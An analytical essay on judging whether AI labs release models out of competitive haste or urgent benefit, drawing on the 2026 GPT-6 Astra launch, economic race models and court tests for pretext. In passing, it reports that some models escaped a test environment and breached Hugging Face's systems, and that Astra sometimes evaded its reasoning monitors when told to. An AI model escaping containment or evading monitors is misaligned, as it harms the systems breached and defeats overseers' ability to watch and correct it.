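# How Outsiders Can Tell Competitive Haste from Urgent Benefit in AI Release Decisions

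## Motive, justification and what outsiders can see

AI companies decide for themselves when to release a new model, and outsiders often dispute their reasons. A company that releases early may say people need the benefits now, while its critics say it is racing a rival. People gave both explanations for OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026.

OpenAI described the launch as late and careful. In July some of its models had escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August the company slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described weeks of work on safeguards and a plan to give the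 most advanced of these abilities to a small group of testers before other defenders. OpenAI started with businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

The other explanation, competitive haste, starts from the timing of the release. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) lists OpenAI's announcements alongside the September 1 launch of Claude Fable 5.1 by Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, noted that Meta and Google updated their models in the same week. Constellation Research thought that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), and the Financial Times, cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*,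 saw the launch as an attempt to regain the technical lead. The head start for selected organizations was also short. One day after the limited launch, Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model was reaching Business customers and subscribers to the Pro plans.

The delay does not show that OpenAI avoided competitive haste, which means releasing earlier than the company would have if no rival had been about to release or gain ground. OpenAI could have released Astra weeks later than it first planned and still weeks earlier than it would have without Anthropic. The opposing claim, urgent benefit, is that waiting would have deprived people of benefits large enough to justify the earlier release. Both claims depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody outside the company knows and people inside it may not know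 either.

### What counts as a release

"Release" covers several acts, and Astra went through most of them. OpenAI's own staff had the model weeks before the launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Internal use can also carry risk, and OpenAI's own rules called for safeguards at that stage too. Selected partners got access next. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the testers with full access to Astra's hacking abilities included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies. Outsiders therefore cannot easily ask those companies what they gained.

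A company can also sell access through an API, an interface that connects a customer's software to a model running on the company's machines. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sent to Astra and $50 per million that the model returned. A model is generally released when any paying or registered user can use it, whether through an API or an app such as ChatGPT. Some companies go further and let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They can't undo this release, and they can't monitor how people use the downloaded copies, tighten the safeguards on them or switch them off, as they could if they had kept the weights.

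Staged release means giving access in steps before general release. It complicates arguments about dates because Astra has at least three: the start of internal use, September 3 for selected organizations, and September 4 for the first wave of subscribers. A critic who says OpenAI released Astra too early should specify which of these came too early, and for whom.

Outsiders get much of their information about such decisions from two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a company's published rules on which risks it must control before it trains or releases a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Once a model meets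 this standard, OpenAI has to strengthen its safeguards both during development and before release.

OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company was also rewriting the framework that summer. Writing about an earlier OpenAI model in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim complained that the public was at the mercy of "a private company grading its own homework." The same complaint applies here, though a published rule still gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

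A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted misuse better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stayed more reliably within the limits that users set, but was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and Astra sometimes evaded them when testers told it to. On September 9, OpenAI added warnings to the card about how far the behavior tests could be trusted. On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions, which a faulty test setup had distorted. Anyone who judged the release on launch day therefore relied partly on figures that later changed. A system card can also describe a model's risks at length without explaining why the company released it when it did.

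### Motive and justification

A company's motive is its actual reason for releasing when it did. The timing was justified if releasing then was better for the people affected than waiting, whatever the motive. A release driven by competition can be justified or unjustified, and so can one driven by urgent benefit, so it is a mistake to infer justification from motive, as people often do ("they were only racing, so it was reckless").

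Suppose a company has a model that finds security flaws in hospital software. The company can release the model now or test it for six more weeks.

- **Benefit motive, justified.** No rival is close. The staff know that criminals are breaking into hospitals, so they release at once, and hospitals repair hundreds of flaws in time.
- **Benefit motive, unjustified.** No rival is close, and the staff are just as sincere. But hospitals take months to install any repair, so six weeks gain them nothing, while criminals put the model to use the same day.
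- **Rivalry motive, unjustified.** The company hears that a competitor will launch next month and drops the remaining tests. Those tests would have found an easy way around the safeguards, and attackers find it instead.
- **Rivalry motive, justified.** The company hears the same news and drops the same tests, but this time the tests would have found nothing serious. Hospitals repair their flaws six weeks sooner, and patients are better off because two companies wanted to beat each other.

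The last case is plausible. In many industries, competition gets useful products to people sooner, and buyers rarely ask whether the seller's motives were good.

Real motives are also mixed. Forlini reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, so helping defenders and winning customers were largely the same activity. Even then, a release counts as competitive haste if it would have come later without the rival.

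Even if justification is what matters to the people affected, outsiders should care about motive, mainly because the company holds most of the evidence on justification. It has the usage records, the unpublished tests and the models still to come. The day before Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios (2026) that much more capable models were on the way, beginning with the words "Take our word for it." Outsiders can test a model's ability themselves, but the results for Astra point in different directions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it level with GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index and five points below Claude Fable 5.1, as Willison (2026) noted, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, found that Astra had more or less reached human level. Neither result measures how many flaws defenders fixed in September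 that they would otherwise have fixed in November.

Outsiders have to rely on what the company says, and a company in a race has reason to overstate benefits that only it can measure. Its claims may still be true, but they are weaker evidence because the company would have made them even if they weren't. Motive also matters for the next release. If the company chose the date because of rivalry and the release went well, the good result was partly luck, and the company may choose the next date for the same reason.

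The commercial stakes in late 2026 were very large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars and were under pressure to justify those valuations with ever better models. It also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies would spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Prices were also falling. In November Anthropic priced its updated models 20% below GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*), and OpenAI advertised its next models partly on lower cost (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

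### When a benefit is urgent

Almost any useful product does some good sooner if it comes out sooner, but a benefit is urgent only if a delay would make people lose it rather than get it later. OpenAI used Astra to turn three hours of camera footage into a promotional video. If the model had come out in October, someone could have made the video then. The benefit to defenders can be more urgent. In its earlier statement on Astra's hacking abilities, OpenAI argued that such models should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. If an attacker finds a weakness first and steals a hospital's patient records, releasing the model later can't undo the theft.

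Even a delay to a minor tool can cause a permanent loss. If a tool that saves an accountant an hour a week arrives four weeks late, she permanently loses four hours. Those hours count, but few people would cut short the testing of a dangerous model to save them. A claim of urgent benefit holds only if delay would cause a permanent loss that outweighs the benefits of waiting longer and that nothing else on the market would prevent. When Hugging Face was fighting off the July breach, Anthropic's models refused to help, so Hugging Face used a freely available Chinese model instead. Defenders therefore had at least one other tool, though perhaps a worse one.

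Astra's strongest candidate for an urgent benefit was its advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI held back from ordinary users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company conceded that the limits would also stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on their own defenses. The next day, subscribers mainly got a better assistant for office work, software and science. By this test, the urgent-benefit claim supports early access for defenders much better than it supports general release in the same week.

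### How an observation can favor one story

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so outsiders have to infer it from what a company does and publishes. An observation is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. It isn't enough for the observation to fit the favored explanation, because it may fit the other just as well.

Take an invented example. Before looking at the dates, an outsider thinks haste and benefit equally likely explanations of a launch, so the odds are 1 to 1. She then learns that the launch came within a week of a rival's. Suppose that a company acting in haste would launch that close to a rival 60% of the time, and a company acting for the benefit of users 30% of the time, by coincidence. The rule for updating is

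odds afterwards = odds before × (probability under haste ÷ probability under benefit)

which gives 1 × (60 ÷ 30) = 2. The odds are now 2 to 1 in favor of haste, or a probability of about 67%. That is a real shift and a long way from proof. Only the ratio matters: 6% and 3% would have had the same effect. The hard part is finding numbers that deserve belief, and economic models of preemption, in which firms move early to get ahead of a rival at the price of a less finished product, are one place to look for them.

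Many observations that seem telling have a likelihood ratio close to 1. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* (2026) quotes a September 1 post in which Altman wrote that "caution is warranted" and that OpenAI would launch its next model soon. A chief executive would write that whether he was sincere or in a hurry. Stated reasons need to pass harder tests than this before they can shift the odds much.

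The date of Astra's launch is weaker evidence than the invented example suggests. When Anthropic, Meta and Google all launch in one week, a company ignoring its rivals could easily launch around the same time as one of them, so the 30% should be higher and the ratio smaller. An outsider also shouldn't multiply the odds again for each journalist who saw a race. The writers at Semafor, Constellation Research and the Financial Times could all see the same launch dates, and if they reasoned from those dates, their three verdicts add little further evidence.

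A company may also have motives other than competition or urgent benefit. It might launch because the model is finished, or because it wants revenue before a stock listing, even without pressure from a rival. Evidence against the urgent-benefit explanation is therefore not automatically evidence of competitive haste.

Some evidence points away from haste. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, the Chinese business news site Yicai reported (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*). A company that cared only about keeping up would seldom hold back a model while a rival launched one. If it would do so 10% of the time, and a company that put users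 first would do so 30% of the time, even odds become 3 to 1 against haste. The true ratio is probably smaller, since a company deep in a race might also hold back a faulty model for fear that a public failure would hurt it more than a late launch. The delay also concerned GPT-6.1, not its predecessor, and OpenAI could have hurried at the beginning of September even if it was patient at the end.

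## What economic models of release races predict

To treat a launch date as evidence, an outsider needs some idea of when a company would release if it were racing and if it were not. Economic models of this choice predict release dates and whether they move earlier or later, but they don't give the probabilities needed for the updating rule. Economists also disagree about whether competition makes releases too early.

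### A race between two firms

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper from March, adapts an older theory of when firms adopt a new technology. Two firms start developing a model at the same moment, and each chooses when to release. Three things matter to them:

- Quality rises with development time t according to q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt). It climbs quickly at first and then flattens out towards 1. The number γ sets the speed.
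- Delay is costly. Income that arrives at time t is worth only e^(−rt) times as much as income today, where r is the discount rate.
- The firm that releases first takes a share α of the market, which is more than half. The other firm gets 1 − α, and if they tie, each gets half.

A firm's payoff is these three things multiplied together: e^(−rt) × q(t) × market share.

A lone firm has the whole market whenever it releases, so it only has to weigh quality against delay. It keeps developing as long as quality is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the discount rate, and it releases when the two are equal. That happens at

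t_M = (1/γ) ln((γ + r)/r).

With a rival, a plan to wait until t_M falls apart. If both firms planned to release on that date, either could gain by going a moment earlier, because quality would hardly change while its market share jumped from a half to α. The other firm would then want to go earlier still. The undercutting stops at the date t* when a firm no longer cares whether it goes first or second. A firm that has lost the race has nothing left to hurry for, so it waits until t_M. The condition is therefore

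α × e^(−rt\*) × q(t\*) = (1 − α) × e^(−rt_M) × q(t_M),

with the leader's payoff on the left and the follower's on the right.

With γ = 1 and r = 0.1, a lone firm releases at ln 11, or about 2.40 periods (about seven months if a period is a quarter). Quality is then 0.91, and the release is worth 0.715 after discounting. If there is a rival and the first firm to release takes 60% of the market, the follower gets 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286. The leader gets the same amount if its discounted quality is 0.286 ÷ 0.6 = 0.477, which it reaches at about 0.72 periods. This fairly modest first-mover advantage therefore cuts development time by 70%, and the leader's model has a quality of only 0.51.

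### Urgency can produce the same date

Suppose instead that a release loses 63% of its value with each period of waiting (r = 1). A lone firm now releases at time ln 2, or about 0.69, with a quality of 0.50. An outsider who saw only the date and the quality could not tell this firm from the patient firm in a race.

The same holds when the firm in a hurry has a rival, as long as it gains nothing from being first (α = 0.5). The table compares the cases and includes the best date for society, which I discuss below.

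| Firm | r | α | First release | Without a rival | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, gains from being first | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 2.40 | 2.64 |
| In a hurry, gains nothing from being first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.29 |
| In a hurry, gains from being first | 1 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 1.29 |

The patient racer and the firm in a hurry differ in how their release dates would change if the rival disappeared. The racer would wait more than three times as long, while the firm in a hurry would not change its plans. The last row describes a firm with mixed motives, whose release still counts as competitive haste.

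In Qi's game, r is the rate at which a firm discounts its own profits, so it stands for urgent benefit only if the firm treats its users' losses from delay as its own. A company about to run out of cash would also have a high r, so keeping its release date after a rival drops out counts against competitive haste but doesn't show concern for users. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly splits the incentive to race into discounting, the contest with rivals and the risk that each firm imposes on others.

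### Why the race ends too early

Qi compares these dates with the one that a planner who cares about everyone would choose. The planner subtracts the harm that a release does to society, which in the example is λ × (1 − q)², where λ is the weight on harm. An unfinished model therefore does much more damage than a nearly finished one. With λ = 1 and r = 0.1, the planner's best date is 2.64.

The racing firms release before this date for two reasons. First, the market share that the leader wins by releasing early comes from the follower, so society gains nothing from the shift and gets a worse model. Second, the firms don't bear the harm their models cause. The race accounts for most of the gap in this example, since a lone firm that ignores harm completely still waits until 2.40.

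Ignoring harm matters more when delay causes large losses. With r = 1, the planner would release at 1.29, almost twice as late as the firm in a hurry, which releases at 0.69. That firm isn't racing anyone and has a real reason to be quick, but it still releases too early. If the release harmed nobody (λ = 0), 0.69 would be exactly the right date. The firm's motive is the same in both cases, so whether its timing is justified depends only on the harm.

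*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and also finds that competing developers always deploy too early. The loss to society grows with the cost of a global disaster and shrinks as safety research nears completion.

### A model in which companies release too rarely

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds the opposite. It uses weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between AI companies, to estimate how buyers choose between models. An appendix uses these estimates to simulate a release race between two firms while the technical frontier advances steadily. Each month, each firm either pays a fixed cost to put a frontier model on sale or lets its current model age.

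If a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each firm releases four times a year. A planner would have each release twelve times, which is the most the model allows, and a cartel would release three times. At a cost of 4%, the competing firms release 1.5 times a year and the planner four times. The gap narrows if buyers are more sensitive to price, but the planner releases more often at every cost for which the authors could compute an equilibrium. (For costs between 1% and 3% they found none of the kind they were looking for.)

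A firm improving its model ignores two effects on others. The better model takes customers from rivals, which is profitable for the firm but no gain to society, and it gives buyers benefits that the firm can't charge for. Under their main pricing assumption, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the business taken from rivals is about three quarters as large as the uncharged benefit. On balance, a small improvement is worth 17% more to society than to the firm, so firms invest too little in improving their models.

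The planner in this model counts only profits and buyers' gains, and the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the market. This is the most important difference from Qi's game, and a fairly small amount of harm would reverse the result. By the paper's figure, a small improvement would be worth less to society than to the firm if it did outsiders damage worth more than 17% of the firm's gain.

Two other assumptions push in the same direction. In Qi's example, the firms together capture the full value of their models, so the firms' own gains already include any benefit of an early release. In Qi's game, waiting also makes a model better and safer, whereas in the OpenRouter simulation the frontier moves at the same speed whatever the firms do, and waiting only saves the cost of a release because no firm uses the extra month for testing.

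I think the two economic models mostly describe different releases. A slightly better office assistant is close to the product in Zhang and colleagues' model, while an AI that can hack into hospitals is closer to the one in Qi's.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give a condition that covers both. Set a lone firm's profit from a safe model at 1 and let C be the benefit to consumers. If the model turns out to be unsafe, it does harm D, of which the firm has to pay L. The firm deploys too readily if

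D/L > 1 + C,

and too reluctantly if the inequality runs the other way. Suppose consumers gain twice as much as the firm, so C = 2. A firm that pays a quarter of the harm (D/L = 4) is too eager, and one that pays half (D/L = 2) is too cautious. Qi's firms pay for none of the harm, which makes them too eager even without a rival. In the OpenRouter simulation there is no harm to pay for, so only the uncharged benefit is left.

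### Rivals can also make each other wait

Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. Each firm can launch now or spend a period testing, and launching reveals whether a model is safe. In an example using their formulas, each model has a 52% chance of being unsafe, a safe model earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 1, and testing catches every fault. Launching now therefore loses 0.04 on average in the first period (0.48 − 0.52). But a firm that launches first keeps 60% of the later market instead of 50% if both models are safe.

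If the two models share all their flaws, they are both safe 48% of the time, and the head start is worth 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.048. That is more than the 0.04 a firm loses by launching alone, so each firm launches whatever the other does, although both would earn more if they both waited. If the flaws are independent, both models are safe only 23% of the time and the head start is worth 0.023. That is less than the 0.04 loss from launching alone but more than the 0.02 each firm loses if both launch and split the market. Each firm then launches only if it expects the other to, which the paper calls a race driven by fear of missing out.

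Competition can also cause delay. When tests are poor and the models are similar, a firm can best test its own model by watching what happens when its rival launches. Each firm would like the other to go first, and both may wait even when launching together would earn them more. A firm that launches soon after a rival may therefore have been hurrying to catch up or waiting to see whether anything went wrong.

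In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) look at the speed of development instead of the release date. Two firms choose speeds between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g. If the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, a disaster may occur at any time and end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's.

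The outcome depends on the disaster rate, averaged in a particular way over the course of a race. Below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms race and can't sustain a shared slower pace. Above (1 − g)a, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety is. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. In between, either pattern can last. The firms would be better off pacing, but one that slows down alone may lose its lead, so a company that is racing may still be sincere when it says it would slow down if its rivals did.

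Secrecy makes restraint harder because, when capabilities become visible only at deployment, a firm can race in private and build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh derive the longest lag between gaining a capability and revealing it at which firms will still pace themselves. For the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 whenever capability is above the threshold, their formula gives a lag of about 0.61 time units. At a disaster rate of 0.6 it gives only 0.09, so when the danger is smaller, even a short period of secrecy can restart the race. OpenAI's staff had such a lag with Astra, which they used for weeks before customers did. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, could shorten this lag.

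### What an outsider could look for

Several of these results are about things that outsiders can observe:

- If a rival cancels or postpones a launch, only a company that was racing it should slow down. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was an event of this kind for its competitors.
- A new competitor should bring releases forward. In the worked example, a third firm moves the first release from 0.72 to 0.28. This assumes that the leader still gets 60% of the market, which seems generous with three firms in it.
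- Where customers find it hard to switch, being first is worth more, so companies should release earlier and spend less time on limited access. (*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the benefits of limited access when defenders get a model before attackers.)
- Qi expects a company with a big improvement to take its time and one with a small improvement to hurry, before rivals catch up. Urgent benefit points the other way, because users lose more from each week's delay when the improvement is big. Qi doesn't derive this prediction from the game, but it would separate the two explanations well if it held.

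Qi also predicts that rivals will release at almost the same time, and cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models. I don't think this prediction follows from the game. If both firms released at 0.72, each would get half of 0.477, or about 0.24. Either could get 0.286 by waiting until 2.40, so one of them would wait. The firms should therefore release far apart. Only the leader is hasty, because the follower picks the date it would have chosen without a rival.

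The gap is probably too wide, because the follower in this game keeps its 40% however late it releases. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks, so real followers have more reason to hurry. But their simulated firms still take turns, with releases one or two months apart when releasing is cheap. Of these models, only the one by Choi and colleagues readily produces simultaneous launches. A cluster of launches is therefore weaker evidence of a race than Qi suggests.

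### Do mandatory delays backfire?

Suppose a regulator makes every company wait a fixed time between announcing a finished model and releasing it, and the company can't change the model during the review. Qi argues that companies would announce earlier by exactly the length of the delay, so they would release on the same day as before but with a less developed model.

In Qi's main example, where the first firm gets 70% of the market, the race ends at 0.38 and a delay of half that length brings the announcement forward to 0.19. Welfare, the planner's measure of benefits minus harm, falls from −0.587 to −1.144. (It is negative to begin with because such early models do more harm than good.)

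The result depends on freezing the model, as Qi acknowledges, but the algebra has a more basic problem. A delay pushes back the leader's and the follower's income by the same amount, so it multiplies both sides of the race condition by the same number, which cancels. Firms therefore still announce at the old date t\*. Qi reaches this step in the appendix but then states that they announce earlier.

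If they announce at t\*, the frozen model comes out later and is no worse than before. In the same example, welfare rises slightly, from −0.587 to about −0.576, because the harm arrives a little later. If the models did more good than harm, the delay would be a small loss. The calculation leaves out the main reason for having a review, which is that reviewers might find a problem.

Qi adds that delays would work if companies could keep improving their models during the wait, but this doesn't follow either, because companies could then announce an unfinished model early, keep working, and release it on the day they had always planned. The wait would make a difference only if it were longer than the whole development time in the race, or if the regulator didn't let it begin until the model was ready.

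## Testing the reasons companies give

The timing of a release may not show whether a company is racing a rival or hurrying to help people, so outsiders also look at the reasons the company gives. They can use the five tests below to check for features that a company racing a rival would find hard to fake.

### Five tests

Does the company name who benefits, and by how much? In July 2021 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, put its predictions of protein structures in a free database. Experiments had established the structure of about 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and DeepMind reported confident predictions for 58%. Biologists could check this against their own proteins, and DeepMind would have been embarrassed if it was wrong. (The claim still doesn't rule out haste, because a team at the University of Washington had published a competing program a week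 earlier.)

Google's announcement of its chatbot Bard in February 2023 fails the same test. One use Google gave was explaining discoveries from a space telescope to a nine-year-old. Nobody could work out from this what people would have lost if Google had waited until April. Google didn't claim that Bard was urgent, but announced it the day before Microsoft presented its own chatbot. A claim can also partly pass the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* names cyber defenders as the beneficiaries and says they have a "defender's window" in which AI may give them a temporary advantage. Outsiders would also need to know roughly how long the window lasts to estimate the harm of a six-week delay.

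A reason is also more credible if the company gave it before making the decision, because the company can't have picked it to suit the result. OpenAI wrote in its Charter of April 2018 that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. Ten months later it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 on those grounds. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, but OpenAI hadn't made up the reason to justify withholding GPT-2.

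Anthropic, by contrast, explained a minor delay after it had happened. Its rules once required a round of safety tests every three months, and it finished one round three days late. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) disclosed the lapse, said the extra days had led to better tests, and noted that the interval was now six months. The explanation may well be true, but Anthropic gave it after missing the deadline, when it could have cited almost any benefit of the delay as the reason.

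A third test is whether the reason stays the same when circumstances change. OpenAI's rule that models with critical abilities need extra safeguards during development dates from April 2025, when it had no such model and the rule didn't restrict its work. The rule applied to Astra in August 2026, and OpenAI stood by it even though doing so delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

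Meta's case for releasing model weights did not last as well. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer than closed ones and that the world needed them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Companies rightly reply to such criticism that their reasons can honestly change when the facts do. But a company should name the new fact, and that fact should support its new position. Zuckerberg named one, but if openness makes AI safer, as he had argued, more powerful AI should have strengthened the case for it. He still had to explain why his old argument no longer held.

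The form of a release should also fit the people who are supposed to need it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it first gave the model's ability to interpret images to a single partner, Be My Eyes, whose app helps blind people. Other users waited until September. Blind people had an obvious need for the feature, and they got it without a general release. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 fit its stated purpose less well. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had not yet published a safety report because the release was experimental, a limited way to gather feedback. By then anyone with a free account could use the model, though a few hundred thousand testers would have given Google plenty of feedback.

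Finally, the company should use the same baseline for benefits and harms. If it argues that rivals would cause the same harm anyway, it must grant that rivals would also supply much of the same benefit. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models. It reported that existing open models scored nearly as well as the larger one on most tests of dangerous biological knowledge, and so the release added little risk. It also said the models lowered barriers for emerging markets and small organizations, which could already download those existing models. OpenAI could answer that a model may add little biological risk but a lot of benefit elsewhere, and it did report better reasoning than open models of similar size. But it measured the added danger much more carefully than the added benefit.

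Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to passing this test. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and defends going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must also set out the benefits, "if any," of continuing and describe how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals'. To use the same baseline for benefits as for risks, Anthropic would also have to subtract the benefits those rivals would provide, but the policy doesn't require this.

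The tests about timing and consistency mostly help outsiders judge a company's motive, because a company that hides its motive has to fit its reasons to each new decision. The tests about beneficiaries and baselines mostly help them judge whether the decision is justified.

### How courts detect pretext

American courts have long experience with reasons that may be false. They call a stated reason that hides the real one a pretext.

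Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a round of layoffs in 1964. He then joined a protest in which drivers stalled their cars to block the roads to the plant. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, Green applied and it turned him down, citing the protest. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out three steps for cases like this, in which nobody has direct proof of discrimination:

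1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer then has to give a legitimate reason for the rejection.
3. The applicant gets a fair chance to show that this reason is a pretext.

The first step is easy to meet. It only rules out the most common innocent explanations, such as a lack of vacancies, and requires the employer to commit to a reason that others can examine. For the third step, the Court said that evidence that McDonnell Douglas had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious would be especially relevant. When the case went back to the lower courts, Green could not show pretext and lost.

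An applicant who proves the stated reason false doesn't automatically win. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the employer's reasons but thought a personal grudge might explain the dismissal, and the Supreme Court held that the judge could rule against the employee. A court may infer discrimination from a false reason, but it doesn't have to. An AI company that gives a false reason for a launch may likewise be hiding something other than a rush to beat competitors.

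*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows the kind of evidence needed to prove that a reason came after the decision. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the administrative record showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, that his staff had looked for another agency to request it, and that he had then approached the attorney general himself. The Justice Department did not make its request until December 2017, and its officials declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

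The Court concluded by five votes to four that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The government dropped the question that July. A different majority in the same case found that Ross could reasonably have chosen to ask the question on the evidence before him. The Court therefore treated motive and justification separately, and Ross lost only on motive. The Court also accepted that officials often have unstated reasons alongside the stated ones, and that this alone is no ground for rejecting a decision. It ruled against Ross because the only reason he gave did not explain what he had done.

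Justice Clarence Thomas warned in a dissent that a judge who already distrusted the administration could pin the facts to a corkboard and connect them with string so that they looked like a conspiracy. Critics of AI companies run the same risk, because anyone with enough launches, posts and interviews to choose from can assemble a sequence that looks suspicious.

Outsiders can use several of the courts' methods. They can ask when a company first wanted a launch date and when it first gave its reason. As in Green's case, they can also compare how the same company treated a similar model when no rival was close. The three steps also divide the work sensibly. A critic who shows that a company cut its testing short after hearing of a rival's launch deserves an explanation, but hasn't proved haste.

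The main difference between the census case and an AI release is outsiders' access to evidence. The challengers in that case had internal emails and sworn testimony because a court ordered the government to produce them. An AI company usually has no legal duty to explain its launch date, and outsiders can't infer much from its silence, which may have many causes. The consequences of a false reason also differ. A court can strike down a government decision because the reason was false, whereas users may be better off with an early release whatever the company's real reason was.

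### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models and learning from how people use each one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), an essay about AGI (AI that is generally smarter than humans), Altman argued that people, policymakers and institutions need time to adapt, and that they adapt better to many small steps than to one large one. OpenAI also can't foresee every problem in the laboratory, so it needs to learn from real use.

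This argument holds up fairly well as a reason for releasing models at all. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a step in its iterative deployment on the day it launched in November 2022, so it didn't make up the argument afterwards. General release also fits the aim, since the public can hardly get used to a product that only a few companies have. But the argument would have supported releasing Astra in September, in October or in the following January, provided that each step was small, so an outsider learns almost nothing from it about why OpenAI chose September.

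The essay also argues for speed. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One reason was that an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang," meaning a surplus of computing power that AI developers could use but don't yet. If chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful while AI research stands still, developers can apply the next key discovery on a huge scale at once, and AI may improve too quickly for anyone to react. If the discovery had come earlier, developers would have had fewer chips to use, and progress would have been smoother.

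A year after the essay, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand global chip production. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. That November Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Critics saw a contradiction, because OpenAI had wanted to avoid a surplus of computing power but was now paying to build more.

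OpenAI could reasonably reply that chips in use are not a surplus. If it trains and runs models on every chip it buys, the gap between available and used computing power stays small. It could add that it had not foreseen how many people would want ChatGPT. This answers only part of the objection, because most chips that serve customers today could later run a much better system. A sudden leap in capability is therefore still possible when a large stock of chips is fully in use.

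The build-out does more to weaken another premise of the case for speed. That case is strongest if the supply of chips grows regardless of what AI companies do. Now that AI companies are paying for much of the growth, slower AI development would also mean fewer chips, so waiting would leave a smaller surplus than Altman's reasoning suggests.

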